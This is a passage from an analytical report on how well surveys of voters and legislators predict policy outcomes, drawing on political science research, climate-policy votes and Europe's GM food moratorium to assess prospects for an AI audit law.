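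The surveys are also reliable on the direction of public opinion. All five that Roser compared found more Americans negative than positive about AI, whatever the wording. Polls by organizations with no stake in a bill lean the same way as polls by advocates of regulation. A Quinnipiac University poll found a large majority for independent safety standards, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten adults want the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. The exact percentages are less reliable, and so is any majority of about 60% from a single question.

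Large gaps between groups in the same survey are also fairly safe to believe. Support for formal regulation differed by 29 points between Democratic and Republican state legislators. Nonresponse could have created that gap only if the ratio of supporters' response rate to opponents' had been more than three times as high among Democrats as among Republicans.

One such gap appears among both legislators and voters. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 74% of Californians supported the safety measures in SB 1047, but only 53% supported the new state division that would oversee them. Democrats and Republicans were 17 points apart on the measures and 32 points apart on the division. The gap on the division is close to the 31-point gap among state legislators on building government expertise in AI, although the two surveys had different sponsors, respondents and questions. An audit bill would therefore probably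 lose more Republican support over who checks the audits than over the audits themselves.

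## How well opinion predicts votes and laws in general

Even accurate survey answers help to judge feasibility only if they predict what legislatures do. Political scientists have tested this for decades on taxes, guns, abortion and other subjects older than AI. Some studies compare legislators' questionnaire answers with their votes, and others compare what majorities want with the policies governments adopt. Legislators' answers predict their votes better than majority opinion predicts policy.

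### Candidates' answers and their votes in Congress

Project Vote Smart, a voter-information nonprofit, sends a questionnaire called the National Political Awareness Test to state and federal candidates in even-numbered years. It covers taxes, abortion, guns, immigration, technology and many other subjects. The answers are public, so candidates know voters and opponents can hold them to what they say.

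Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001), in *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, compared House members' votes with their answers to a survey of candidates in the 1996 and 1998 campaigns. Researchers who use the survey code each answer as yes or no and combine the answers into a score from liberal to conservative, so they can compare members of different parties with similar scores. If a moderate Democrat and a moderate Republican gave matching answers but predictably split on a bill, the most likely cause is party.

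Ansolabehere and colleagues found that preferences and party both mattered. On about 40% of roll calls, party had a detectable effect beyond what members' survey answers predicted. This doesn't mean that party accounts for 40% of how members vote.

The true share could be higher or lower. A questionnaire measures preferences imperfectly, so some of the apparent party effect may come from views it didn't cover. Candidates may also have adjusted their answers to match the party platform, which would hide part of the party's influence.

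A member's answers also stay useful for years. *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, 2022) followed 698 House candidates who completed the test at least twice between 1996 and 2008. Those who served in Congress made up about 28% of all House members in that period, and their positions barely changed while they were in office. The parties moved apart on these questions because new members, mostly Republicans, were more extreme than the people they replaced.

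If the same were true of AI policy, the 2026 elections would matter more for AI oversight than any effort to persuade sitting members. But Moskowitz and colleagues studied subjects on which most politicians had settled views. Local officials' support for regulating AI rose 18 points in one year, so a legislator's survey answer about AI probably goes out of date faster than one about abortion.

### Where party pressure is strongest

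Snyder and Groseclose (1997), in *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, measured party pressure using roll-call votes rather than surveys. They estimated members' preferences from lopsided votes, on which leaders have little reason to pressure members, and then looked for party differences on close votes. They found pressure in almost every Congress from 1871 to 1995. In the postwar House, it was especially common on procedural votes, such as votes to set the terms of debate or end it, and on budgets, taxes and social welfare.

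*On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting* argues that this method tends to find too much party influence. It instead uses the Rice index, the gap between the percentages of a party voting yes and no, so a party that splits 90 to 10 scores 80. It compares the observed scores with those expected if party pressure never varied. This stricter test still found party influence in all but one Congress between 1877 and 1999, again mainly on procedure and on issues that define a party's image.

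Procedural votes make it especially hard to forecast a bill's fate from a survey. In the invented case, 239 House members backed the actual text of the audit bill. If leaders opposed it and a tenth of those supporters, 24 members, sided with them on a motion to bring it to the floor, only 215 would remain, three short of a majority, and the bill would fail without a vote on its text.

The parties may also differ in how much members listen to their leaders. In a 2016 survey of senior congressional aides, 55% of aides to Democrats called information from party leaders extremely or very important to their advice, compared with 21% of aides to Republicans (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018, *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*). Republicans were then openly at odds with their leadership, so the figures may look different today.

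### How often policy matches the majority

Political scientists measure the link between opinion and policy by congruence and responsiveness. Matsusaka (2025) defines congruence by the distance between what a legislator does, Y, and what constituents prefer, Y*. One measure is −|Y − Y*|, which is highest when the two are equal. Responsiveness is the slope β in the equation Y = α + βY* + e, where e is the error. A positive β means legislators do more of something when their voters want more of it.

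Responsiveness and congruence can give opposite impressions. Suppose voters in three districts want audit rules with a strictness of 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and their legislators vote for 1, 3 and 5. Responsiveness is perfect (β = 1), because the legislators' votes rise point for point with what their voters want. But congruence is poor, because each legislator votes for a rule three points less strict than the district wants (α = −3).

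American states with more liberal citizens have more liberal policies overall, but specific policies often fail to match majority opinion. In 2012 the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips estimated support for 39 policies in each state and found that policy agreed with the majority only about half the time. They called the shortfall a "democratic deficit". *Democratic deficit on salient issues* later found a deficit again in newer data on immigration and health care. Matsusaka's *Popular Control of Public Policy* covered ten high-profile issues in all 50 states and found only slightly more agreement.

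Individual legislators match their voters somewhat more often than state policies do. Matsusaka (2024) studied nine states where citizens can collect signatures to force a public vote on a law the legislature has passed. The results show how each district voted on the same law as its legislator, so the comparison doesn't depend on a pollster's wording. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) also cites a calculation by Ahler and Broockman for members of the US House.

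| What researchers compared with majority opinion | Share that matched |
|---|---|
| State policies on 39 questions (Lax and Phillips) | About half |
| State policies on 10 high-profile issues | 59% |
| 4,094 votes by state legislators on 32 laws | 66% |
| Votes by House Democrats, 2008–16 | 69% |
| Votes by House Republicans, 2008–16 | 52% |

Random choices between two options would match the majority about 50% of the time, so even 66% is a modest improvement. The 32 laws were also unusual, since each was controversial enough for opponents to force a public vote. Legislators may match the majority more often on laws that nobody challenges.

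Legislators who vote as their constituents want aren't necessarily following them. Matsusaka (2025, *Journal of Politics*) concludes that elections usually select people who share their district's general outlook, and that these people then vote according to their own ideology, largely regardless of what constituents want on a particular bill. Party pressure explained only a modest part of the votes that went against the district. If Matsusaka is right, a survey of legislators' own views should forecast their votes better than a poll of their districts.

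Opinion appears to predict policy better in Europe. In a 2019 study of specific policy issues in 31 European democracies, Anne Rasmussen, Stefanie Reher and Dimiter Toshkov found a strong relationship and substantial congruence between opinion and policy. The contrast with Lax and Phillips may partly reflect the choice of issues, because a study that includes many settled questions will find more agreement than one that concentrates on disputes.

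### Affluent citizens and interest groups

A majority can also get its way because more powerful people happen to agree with it. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated what people with middle and high incomes wanted, recorded which interest groups supported or opposed it, and checked whether it happened within four years.

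In a single statistical model, Gilens and Page found that affluent citizens and business groups had substantial independent influence on policy, while average citizens had little or none. Policy change was also difficult for everyone. Even when about 80% of the public favored a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

Other political scientists dispute what this shows about inequality. Peter Enns argued in 2015 that the preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans are so similar that the middle class would get much the same policies whichever group the government followed. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same 1,779 issues and found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 issues where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. Researchers also have trouble modeling the separate influence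 of two groups that nearly always want the same thing, so the estimate of "little or none" for average citizens' influence is less certain than it sounds.

These replies do less to weaken the finding about business groups, which is more relevant to AI oversight. In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, high-status respondents also preferred safety to innovation, though less strongly than other people did. The clearest conflict over AI rules is therefore between most of the public and some of the companies the rules would bind.

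### What politicians think voters want

Legislators can follow public opinion only as they understand it. In October 2014, Broockman and Skovron asked state legislators and candidates what percentage of people in their district would agree with specific proposals. They received 1,803 replies, a response rate of 20.8%. A screening question ended the survey for anyone who wasn't personally a candidate. They compared the guesses with the results of a survey of 56,200 Americans that used almost the same wording.

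| Proposal | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Abortion always allowed as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for undocumented immigrants with jobs and no felonies | 46% | 37% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Police may question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
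| Employers may refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |

The politicians underestimated support for all five liberal proposals and overestimated it for both conservative ones. Their estimates rose steadily with real support but were shifted in a conservative direction, much like those of the three legislators in the example above. Both parties made these errors, though Republicans' were larger, and politicians in close races were no more accurate.

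Broockman and Skovron suspect the error comes from who contacts politicians. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office to express an opinion. They add that the error could shrink or reverse if other groups became more active, and that it did not appear in earlier decades.

Congressional aides were no more accurate. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed chiefs of staff, legislative directors and similar aides, and 101 replied (9.6%). Of these aides, 91% underestimated their constituents' support for background checks on gun buyers. Every aide to a Democrat underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health care law, and nearly every aide to a Republican overestimated it. Across the five issues surveyed, aides in the same party mostly couldn't tell a more supportive district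 from a less supportive one.

More than 80% of these aides said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice. In interviews, aides said their offices log calls, letters and emails and often use the tallies when recommending how to vote. The tallies are a reasonable record of the constituents who contact the office, but a poor estimate of what other constituents think.

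Interest groups seem to add to the error. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups gave less accurate estimates of constituents' opinions. In an experiment, aides also treated messages from businesses as more representative of constituents than messages from ordinary people. A list experiment, which asks people how many statements apply to them without asking which ones, suggested that about 45% of aides had changed their opinion of a bill after a group donated to their member's campaign. With about 100 respondents, that estimate is very rough.

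### Disagreement about the direction of the error

Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023), in *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*, repeated the test in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. They interviewed 866 members of national and regional parliaments face to face, and 81% overestimated how conservative the public was. The share ranged from 64% in French-speaking Belgium to 92% in Canada. The exception was immigration, where Canadian and German politicians overestimated how liberal voters were. Conservatives did not consistently contact politicians more than others did, so the explanation given for the American result doesn't fit these countries well.

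Part of the error may come from the question format. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026), in *Beyond the mean*, asked 788 Canadian municipal politicians to place their average constituent on a left–right scale, and also to draw how all their constituents were spread along it. The average of the drawings was much closer to the truth and halved the overestimate of constituents' conservatism. Politicians usually began drawing with people whose views resembled their own, which increased the overestimate among politicians on the right and partly offset it among those on the left.

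In *The people think what I think*, Furnas and LaPira (2024) give more weight to projection, the tendency to assume that others share one's views. They surveyed lobbyists, civil servants, journalists and other influential people who don't run for office. According to Baldwin, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"*, strong supporters of a policy overestimated public support by about ten points, and strong opponents underestimated it by about ten points. In the Niskanen Center's interview with Furnas, *Elites misperceive the public*, the host noted that the study gave less support to the idea that elites generally overestimate how conservative the public is.

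Both accounts predict that a conservative politician who opposes AI regulation will underestimate how many voters want it. They disagree about a liberal who favors regulation. The liberal will overestimate public support if politicians project their own views onto voters, but may underestimate it if politicians generally imagine voters as conservative. The surveys of officials about AI don't appear to have asked them to estimate their constituents' views, so we don't know which mistake is more common. Still, politicians could underestimate even broad support for AI regulation. They thought their voters were evenly divided on gun background checks, which had 84% support, and 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they favored independent safety standards for AI.

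### When opinion is a better guide

Lax and Phillips found that policy was more likely to agree with the majority on issues that got more public attention. Butler and Walgrave, using surveys from Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, found that politicians judged public opinion more accurately when they thought an issue mattered to voters, but not necessarily when it actually did. Attention is no guarantee, since gun control was a prominent subject in 2014. AI ranked well below the economy as an issue in the 2026 elections, which weakens the link between polls and votes on AI for now.

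Forecasts are also more accurate when the poll question describes the measure legislators will vote on. Matsusaka's study of 32 laws was the ideal case because voters and legislators judged the same text. Ballot measures on climate policy and on labels for genetically modified food allow similar comparisons between polls and the text voted on.

The evidence on veto players is less clear. The 43% success rate for very popular changes in Washington is what one would expect in a system with several veto players. But Rasmussen and colleagues found very little evidence that political institutions affected the link between opinion and policy in Europe. One possible reason is that extra veto players block laws the majority opposes as well as laws it wants, so their effects on how well policy matches opinion partly cancel out. That would not help supporters of AI oversight much, since they mostly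 want new laws passed.

Lax and Phillips found that interest groups had more effect on whether state policy was too liberal or too conservative for the majority than on how often it differed from majority opinion. If AI companies fight a bill harder than its supporters defend it, lawmakers will tend to choose something weaker than voters want. Several AI companies have already agreed to hire outside auditors, though, so they may resist a bill that requires audits less than one that adds fines or a new regulator.

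## What surveys predicted in climate policy

Pollsters asked about limits on carbon emissions decades before they asked about AI, and voters or legislators have since decided on many of those proposals. Politicians tend to think the public wants less climate policy than polls suggest, and votes on actual measures show that they are sometimes right.

### What politicians expect voters to accept

For *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2017), Mildenberger and Tingley ran six surveys in the United States and China between 2014 and 2016, asking people for their own opinions and then for the percentage of the population that would agree. Among the Americans surveyed, 64% expected the United States to keep its promises under a 2014 climate accord with China. Those who expected this guessed that 59% of Americans agreed with them, while those who doubted it guessed that only 40% of Americans expected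 it. Both groups guessed too low, and each group's guess leaned toward its own opinion.

The 1,054 international relations scholars who answered the same questions also gave estimates of others' views that leaned toward their own. So did the congressional aides surveyed in 2016, who underestimated support for regulating carbon dioxide.

British members of Parliament make similar errors about energy projects. YouGov surveyed 108 MPs in April 2025 for the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), a nonprofit that supports climate action. Johnstone's *Confusion among MPs over net zero* compares the MPs' expectations with a separate poll of the public.

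| New project in the local area | MPs who expected constituents to oppose it | MPs who expected support | What the public said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind | 44% | 16% | 69% support |
| Solar | 36% | 16% | 73% support |
| Fracking for gas | 79% | 5% | 61% oppose |

MPs correctly expected local opposition to fracking but overestimated it for wind and solar, so they seem to expect opposition to almost anything built nearby. ECIU's *Poll reveals MPs’ misconceptions over onshore wind* reports a similar error in a 2018 survey, in which 52% of MPs thought that more than a fifth of the public strongly opposed onshore wind, when the true figure was 2%.

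*Public support for climate action is underestimated in the German political domain*, by Sevincer, Hostlowsky and colleagues, reports the largest of these surveys. The survey went by email to 6,074 German politicians, from town councils up to the federal parliament, and 1,599 politicians or their offices replied (26%). Respondents estimated public support for information campaigns fairly accurately but greatly underestimated support for climate taxes and laws.

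The politicians also underestimated how many Germans would give 1% of their income to fight climate change. The error was 29 percentage points when the researchers used their own online sample of the public, and 56 points when they used an earlier telephone survey. The two surveys of the public differ by about 27 points, almost as much as the smaller estimate of the error.

*United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute* (Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti, 2025) reports a survey of 191 people at the 2024 assembly, which officials from many countries attend. On average, respondents guessed that 37% of the world's population would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, compared with the 69% who had told pollsters they would.

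Nobody in these polls had to pay anything, though. A politician who is asked what voters would accept may be thinking about an election campaign in which opponents will talk about the cost. Some of what researchers count as a misperception could therefore be a reasonable forecast. Carbon-price ballots are a good test of this because voters decide on a specific measure.

### Carbon prices on the ballot in Washington State

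Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon price twice. The 2016 proposal, Initiative 732, would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a metric ton and then $25, and used the money to cut other taxes and pay rebates to low-income workers. Its designers hoped that returning the money would win over conservatives, but the proposal divided the left. The state Democratic Party opposed it, and a coalition of environmental, labor and community groups refused to back it because it provided no money for clean energy. About 41% voted yes.

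The 2018 proposal, Initiative 1631, was designed to fix that problem. It would have charged a fee starting at $15 a ton and spent the proceeds on clean energy, forests and communities affected by pollution. Most of the left united behind it, and in early October it led 50% to 36% in a Crosscut/Elway poll. Opponents, mainly oil companies, spent about $31 million, roughly twice as much as supporters, and the initiative won only 43% of the vote.

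In a 2019 paper on both votes, the economists Soren Anderson and Ioana Marinescu and the political scientist Boris Shor estimated that the campaigns reduced support by about 20 points. They attributed opposition in the average precinct to resistance to higher energy prices, and about 90% of the differences between precincts to ideology. Conservative areas preferred the 2016 version and liberal areas preferred the 2018 version, but neither version won enough votes from the other side to pass.

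Oil company advertising can't be the whole explanation, since the 2016 measure lost by more even though the campaign against it was much cheaper. The cost was easy to understand in both years, because a carbon price raises gas prices.

In 2021, three years after Washington State's voters rejected a carbon fee, its Democratic legislature passed a law that caps emissions and makes companies buy permits. BP, which had given millions to defeat the 2018 fee, supported the law. Opponents blamed it for higher gas prices and put a repeal on the ballot in 2024, but about 62% of voters chose to keep the law.

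Voters in the same state rejected a carbon price twice and then voted to keep one. By 2024, permit revenue was funding buses, ferries and other projects that people would have lost under repeal, and the law's defenders had more campaign money than its opponents. A poll taken before a law passes may be a poor guide to whether voters will defend it afterward.

### Two Swiss referendums

Switzerland's revised CO2 Act had the support of the government, parliament and every large party except the right-wing Swiss People's Party. It would have allowed higher charges on motor fuel and heating oil, taxed airline tickets, and returned much of the money to residents and businesses. The People's Party and the oil and car lobbies called it expensive, useless and unfair. In June 2021, 51.6% of voters rejected it.

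Two years later the Swiss approved a different climate law. It set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and offered about 3.2 billion francs in subsidies, mostly to help people replace heating systems, but contained no new taxes. The People's Party was again the only large party against it. The Swiss broadcaster SRG commissioned polls before both votes:

| Law | First poll | Last poll | Result |
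|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 Act, with taxes and charges (June 2021) | 60% | 54% | 48.4% |
| Climate and Innovation Act, with subsidies (June 2023) | 72% | 63% | 59.1% |

The comparison comes close to isolating the effect of design, since the country and the party positions were nearly the same, but other conditions differed. The 2021 ballot also included two proposals to restrict pesticides, which brought many rural voters to the polls, and by 2023 Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made dependence on imported gas a separate concern.

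Support for both laws fell about 12 points between the first poll and the vote, so the campaign did not reduce support for the taxes much more than for the subsidies. The law without taxes passed because it started with enough support to keep a majority after the drop.

If support for an AI measure eroded in the same way, a measure with 60% in an early poll would fail and one with 75% would pass. But few AI measures will go to a referendum, and legislators can be harder or easier to sway than voters.

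### Three federal votes in the United States

American opinion on climate regulation has been fairly steady since 2008, while Congress has done three quite different things. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities over that period, about 70% or more of respondents have usually supported regulating carbon dioxide as a pollutant.

| Measure | Who controlled Congress | What it did | House | Senate |
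|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap-and-trade bill, 2009–10 | Democrats, with up to 60 Senate seats | Limited emissions and put a price on them | Passed, 219–212 | No vote |
| Inflation Reduction Act, 2022 | Democrats, with 50 Senate seats and the vice president | Paid for clean energy, mostly through tax credits | Passed, 220–207 | Passed, 51–50 |
| Partial repeal, 2025 | Republicans, with 53 Senate seats | Ended many of those credits early | Passed, 218–214 | Passed, 51–50 |

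A level of support that hardly changed cannot explain why Congress killed one measure, passed another and then dismantled much of it.

The 2009 bill would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll that June, 75% of adults thought the federal government should regulate greenhouse gases, but only 52% supported a cap-and-trade system. Support was 56% if the system added $10 a month to the respondent's electric bill and 44% if it added $25. A legislator could have found reasons in this poll to vote for or against the bill.

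Forty-four House Democrats voted against the bill, many of them from districts that depended on coal or heavy industry. Senate leaders gave up in July 2010 because they couldn't find 60 votes.

The Inflation Reduction Act avoided both problems. It contained about $370 billion for energy and climate and very little that would raise a household's bills. Because it dealt with taxes and spending, Democrats could also use budget reconciliation, which lets a simple majority pass a bill in the Senate. The act passed without Republican votes, even though Democrats had about ten fewer Senate seats than in 2009.

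Subsidies were easier to pass but did not build much public attachment. In a Washington Post–University of Maryland poll in July 2023, about seven in ten Americans had heard little or nothing about the Inflation Reduction Act. The law's benefits went heavily to Republican districts, and in March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending its energy credits. In July, only two House Republicans voted against the bill that cut the credits back. That bill also extended President Trump's tax cuts, so voting to save the credits would have meant opposing the party's main priority.

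The 21 signatures did not predict the vote, even though they were a public, specific statement about the policy at issue. Almost all the evidence available on AI is weaker than that.

### How British MPs changed their minds

Britain has surveyed its legislators on climate more regularly than most countries. Carbon Brief's *Polling finds widespread doubt amongst Conservative MPs about climate science* reports that only three Conservative MPs voted against the Climate Change Act of 2008. By July 2014 the parties disagreed on how to carry it out, with 16% of Conservative MPs supporting onshore wind power, compared with more than three quarters of Labour MPs.

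The 2014 survey was a good guide to wind policy, and the views of the governing party's MPs were a better guide than public opinion. After the Conservatives won a majority in 2015, they changed planning rules, effectively banning new onshore wind farms in England. The ban lasted in some form for nine years, although around 70% of the public supported such projects. Labour lifted it within days of taking office in July 2024.

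But MPs' answers also depend on what their leaders are saying. Conservative support for the law requiring net zero emissions by 2050 rose and then collapsed within about a year:

| When YouGov asked | All MPs who supported the target | Conservative MPs who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortly before the July 2024 election | 76% | 70% |
| After the election | 94% | 81% |
| April 2025 | 84% | 40% |

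The first two rows come from Current±'s *Net zero MPs support 2050 target but misunderstand tech, poll finds* and *New parliament considerably ‘greener’ than its predecessor, MP survey suggests* (2024), and the last from Johnstone.

The election replaced many MPs, which explains most of the first change. It can't explain the second, because the Conservative MPs were almost all the same in early 2025 as in autumn 2024. But the party had a new leader, Kemi Badenoch, who took over in November 2024 and called the target impossible in March 2025.

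A sample of 108 MPs would contain only about 20 Conservatives, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain a 41-point drop. Unlike these MPs, the American candidates of 1996 to 2008 hardly changed their positions once they were in Congress.

Whether the public has followed is disputed. IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), from a progressive think tank, put support for the target at around 60%, called a voter backlash largely a myth, and found that Conservative MPs underestimated public support by about 18 points. Its tracking data ended in October 2025. *Net Zero by 2050 law loses majority support* (Fisher, 2026) used a question that the polling firm Deltapoll has asked in the same words since 2019. Approval of the law fell from 59% in 2023 to 52% in 2025 and 46% in August 2026, and disapproval rose from 11% to 19%.

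The polls disagree partly because they offer different answers. Deltapoll lets people say that they neither approve nor disapprove, and 28% did. In a YouGov poll for ECIU, reported by Smeeton in *June temp record broken as Parliament votes on climate targets*, 63% said the country should be trying to meet the target and 29% said it shouldn't, so only 8% gave neither answer. Deltapoll's wording stayed the same, so the decline in its series is still real. King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* (2026) also found that 26% of the public said Britain doesn't need to reach net zero by 2050 or should have no target, up from 9% in 2021.

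*Zero sum game* (2026), a report by MPs on the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, attributes the end of the political consensus to the gas price shock and the cost of living. Prices probably mattered, but the timing better fits voters taking cues from their parties. Disapproval in Deltapoll's series was 8% in April 2022, as energy bills were soaring, and 11% in June 2024, then 18% in a March 2025 poll that began three days after Badenoch's speech. With only one poll a year, the rise cannot be dated precisely, and some of it may have come before the speech. *Opposition and apathy* (2026), Persuasion UK's research behind IPPR's report, likewise found that politicians polarized first and that support then weakened among right-leaning voters.

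Persuasion UK considers falling attention a bigger danger to climate policy than hostility. Support also weakens when a policy brings cost or inconvenience, and MPs are aware of this. In interviews described in Lancaster University's *Lancaster research shows UK politicians shifting from ‘stealth’ to ‘pragmatism’*, they were confident about renewable energy and green jobs but wary of measures that would reduce car use or force people to replace gas boilers.

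### What carries over to AI

Household costs were a major reason carbon prices lost support, and most proposals for AI oversight would not raise those costs in the same way. The invented audit bill would make a handful of companies pay for auditors, and few voters would notice the expense. Support for it should therefore hold up better in a campaign than support for a carbon tax did. Opponents would have to point to less direct harms, such as lost jobs or an advantage for China, though the California Chamber of Commerce's poll on SB 1047 suggests that warnings about jobs can work.

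Concern about electricity bills usually works against climate regulation, but it may help supporters of restrictions on AI. *Crossed wires*, a May 2026 survey by the communications consultancy FGS Global, found that 54% of British adults wanted to cap the number of data centers to protect bills, compared with 26% of the 101 MPs it polled. Support for a cap would not transfer to audits, however.

The AI industry's lobby is young, while oil and coal companies had decades of relationships with legislators and provided jobs and tax revenue in particular districts. Coal-state Democrats voted against the 2009 bill for reasons that had little to do with party. Few members of Congress have a comparable local interest in leading AI developers, though data centers may create one. However, AI companies have a lot of money and are already spending it on elections. BP's switch from fighting a fee to supporting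 a permit system shows that an industry's position can depend on how a rule is designed.

Congress probably could not pass an AI audit law through budget reconciliation, the process it used in 2022 to pass the climate provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act. Reconciliation covers taxes and spending, and Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. An audit requirement would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, as cap-and-trade did. Congress could use reconciliation to fund a testing agency or create tax credits for safety research, but these measures would be closer to the Inflation Reduction Act than to a binding rule.

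The other difference is party sorting, in which supporters and opponents of a policy end up in opposite parties. AI is arguably still at an earlier stage of this than climate policy, since most Republican voters and some Republicans in Congress want stricter rules. If so, legislators still have time to pass a law before the parties' positions become fixed.

The climate record suggests that this time can be short. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported cap-and-trade, but in June 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for it. Britain's Conservative MPs shifted about as quickly in 2025, also after a change in party leadership.

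The opposing view is that AI is already becoming a partisan issue in the same way climate did, as the partisan divide in Congress's public statements suggests. Republican voters are less favorable to AI than the Republicans who represent them, but they may not have adopted their party's position yet.

The second view fits the evidence on officials better, and the first fits the evidence on voters. This resembles British climate politics in early 2025, when Conservative MPs had largely abandoned the net zero target but most Conservative voters still supported it. In climate policy, politicians' positions predicted what governments did next better than voters' positions did.

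## What surveys predicted in biotechnology policy

Voters had a fair idea of what carbon prices would cost them because they already bought gasoline and heating oil. Genetically modified (GM) food, made from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, was more like AI than carbon pricing was. It was new when pollsters first asked about it, a few large companies developed it, and governments had not decided whether it needed its own rules.

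### Europe's halt on new GM crops

From 1990 the European Community required member governments to assess the risks of each GM plant before anyone could sell it. Skogstad (2011), in *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union*, traces how this system broke down. The Commission approved a GM soybean in April 1996 and a GM corn in early 1997, both over the objections of member states. Austria, Italy, Luxembourg and France then banned products the Community had approved, and no new crop won approval after October 1998.

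In June 1999 ministers from Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block all approvals until new labeling and tracing rules were in place, according to edie's *Environment Ministers Freeze GMO authorisations*. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, enough to prevent a qualified majority. The Commission could legally have approved crops without them, as it had in 1997, but it approved none until 2004.

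The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, covered GM food in 1996 and late 1999. Gaskell (2000), in *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union*, grouped people by whether they thought GM food useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging. Many gave incomplete or mixed answers, and the results differ greatly depending on whether those people are included.

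| View of GM food | 1996, those with a clear view | 1999, those with a clear view | 1996, everyone | 1999, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support, including people who see some risk | 61% | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| Oppose | 39% | 53% | 20% | 24% |
| Incomplete or mixed answers | – | – | 48% | 55% |

Support for GM food fell by 11 points among all respondents, while opposition grew by only four. Among those with a clear view, the majority shifted from support to opposition. Europe stopped approving GM crops when about a quarter of its people firmly opposed GM food and more than half had no clear position.

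The earlier survey was also a poor guide to which governments would act.

| Country | Rank in 1996 (1 = least supportive of biotechnology) | Opposed to GM food in 1999, of those with a clear view | Declared a block in June 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1 | 70% | No |
| Germany | 2 | 51% | No |
| Sweden | 3 | 59% | No |
| Denmark | 4 | 65% | Yes |
| Luxembourg | 5 | 70% | Yes |
| France | 9 | 65% | Yes |
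| Greece | 11 | 81% | Yes |
| Italy | 12 | 51% | Yes |

Greece and Italy were among the more supportive of the 15 member states in 1996, yet both joined the block. The 1999 figures fit much better, since four of the five countries with the most opposition had signed the blocking declaration. The fifth, Austria, signed a milder declaration, published by the Danish Parliament, that promised "a thoroughly precautionary approach". So did the Netherlands, where only 25% of people with a clear view opposed GM food. The 1999 interviews took place months after the blocking declaration, however, so governments and campaigners may have shaped the answers.

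### Mad cow disease and the supermarkets

In March 1996 the British government admitted that bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, might infect people who ate beef, after years of denying it. The European Commission approved the GM soybean a month later. Skogstad argues that campaigners used BSE to discredit the scientific committees that were now vouching for GM food. Trust was already low in some countries, and *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops* points to the earlier scandal over blood contaminated with HIV, which led to criminal convictions of several officials. In December 1998, as ministers prepared to discuss a moratorium, an article on European Sources Online quoted a view that the GM dispute was partly "a knock-on effect from the BSE affair".

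Public opinion fits this explanation. Gaskell found that Europeans were strongly positive about using GM bacteria to make medicines, neutral about growing GM crops, and opposed only to GM food.

British retailers began dropping GM ingredients before the law changed. Marks & Spencer banned them in March 1999, and Sainsbury's, Safeway and Tesco followed, according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*. Gaskell notes that the chains were mostly protecting their competitive position and did not claim the food was unsafe, but people in focus groups took the withdrawals as proof that it was. Levidow and Bijman (2002), in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, add that supermarkets had become more sensitive to consumers' worries because they sold so many own-brand products. A minority of worried customers was enough to persuade the chains, since they lost little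 by dropping an ingredient that shoppers had never asked for.

For most safety questions, AI has no equivalent of shoppers refusing to buy a food, because the people who use a chatbot are seldom the people a catastrophic failure would harm. Large business customers and insurers come closest to filling that role.

### Trust recovered but support did not

A 2001 directive and further laws in 2003 ended the halt in approvals. They required long-term monitoring of GM crops, labels on GM food and records that track it "from farm to fork", and left risk assessment to a new, independent European Food Safety Authority. Skogstad found that companies agreed to labels because they wanted approvals to restart, while Greenpeace agreed because it expected shoppers to reject GM food once they could identify it.

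Trust had largely recovered by 2005. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* (Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues, 2006) reported that trust in scientists and the biotechnology industry had risen substantially since 1999, and that people trusted the EU more than their own governments to regulate the technology. Yet 58% of those with a clear view still opposed GM food. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* (Ichim, 2020) reported that support for developing GM food, a simpler measure, fell from 50% in 1996 to 39% in 1999 and 26% in 2010, although the EU had gained 12 members by 2010.

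Ichim argues that opinion has since softened, citing a fall in the share of people worried about GM ingredients from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019. *Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* puts reluctance about GM food at 60% in 2019. The 27% and 60% figures can't be measures of the same thing, and most of the apparent fall probably comes from a change in the question.

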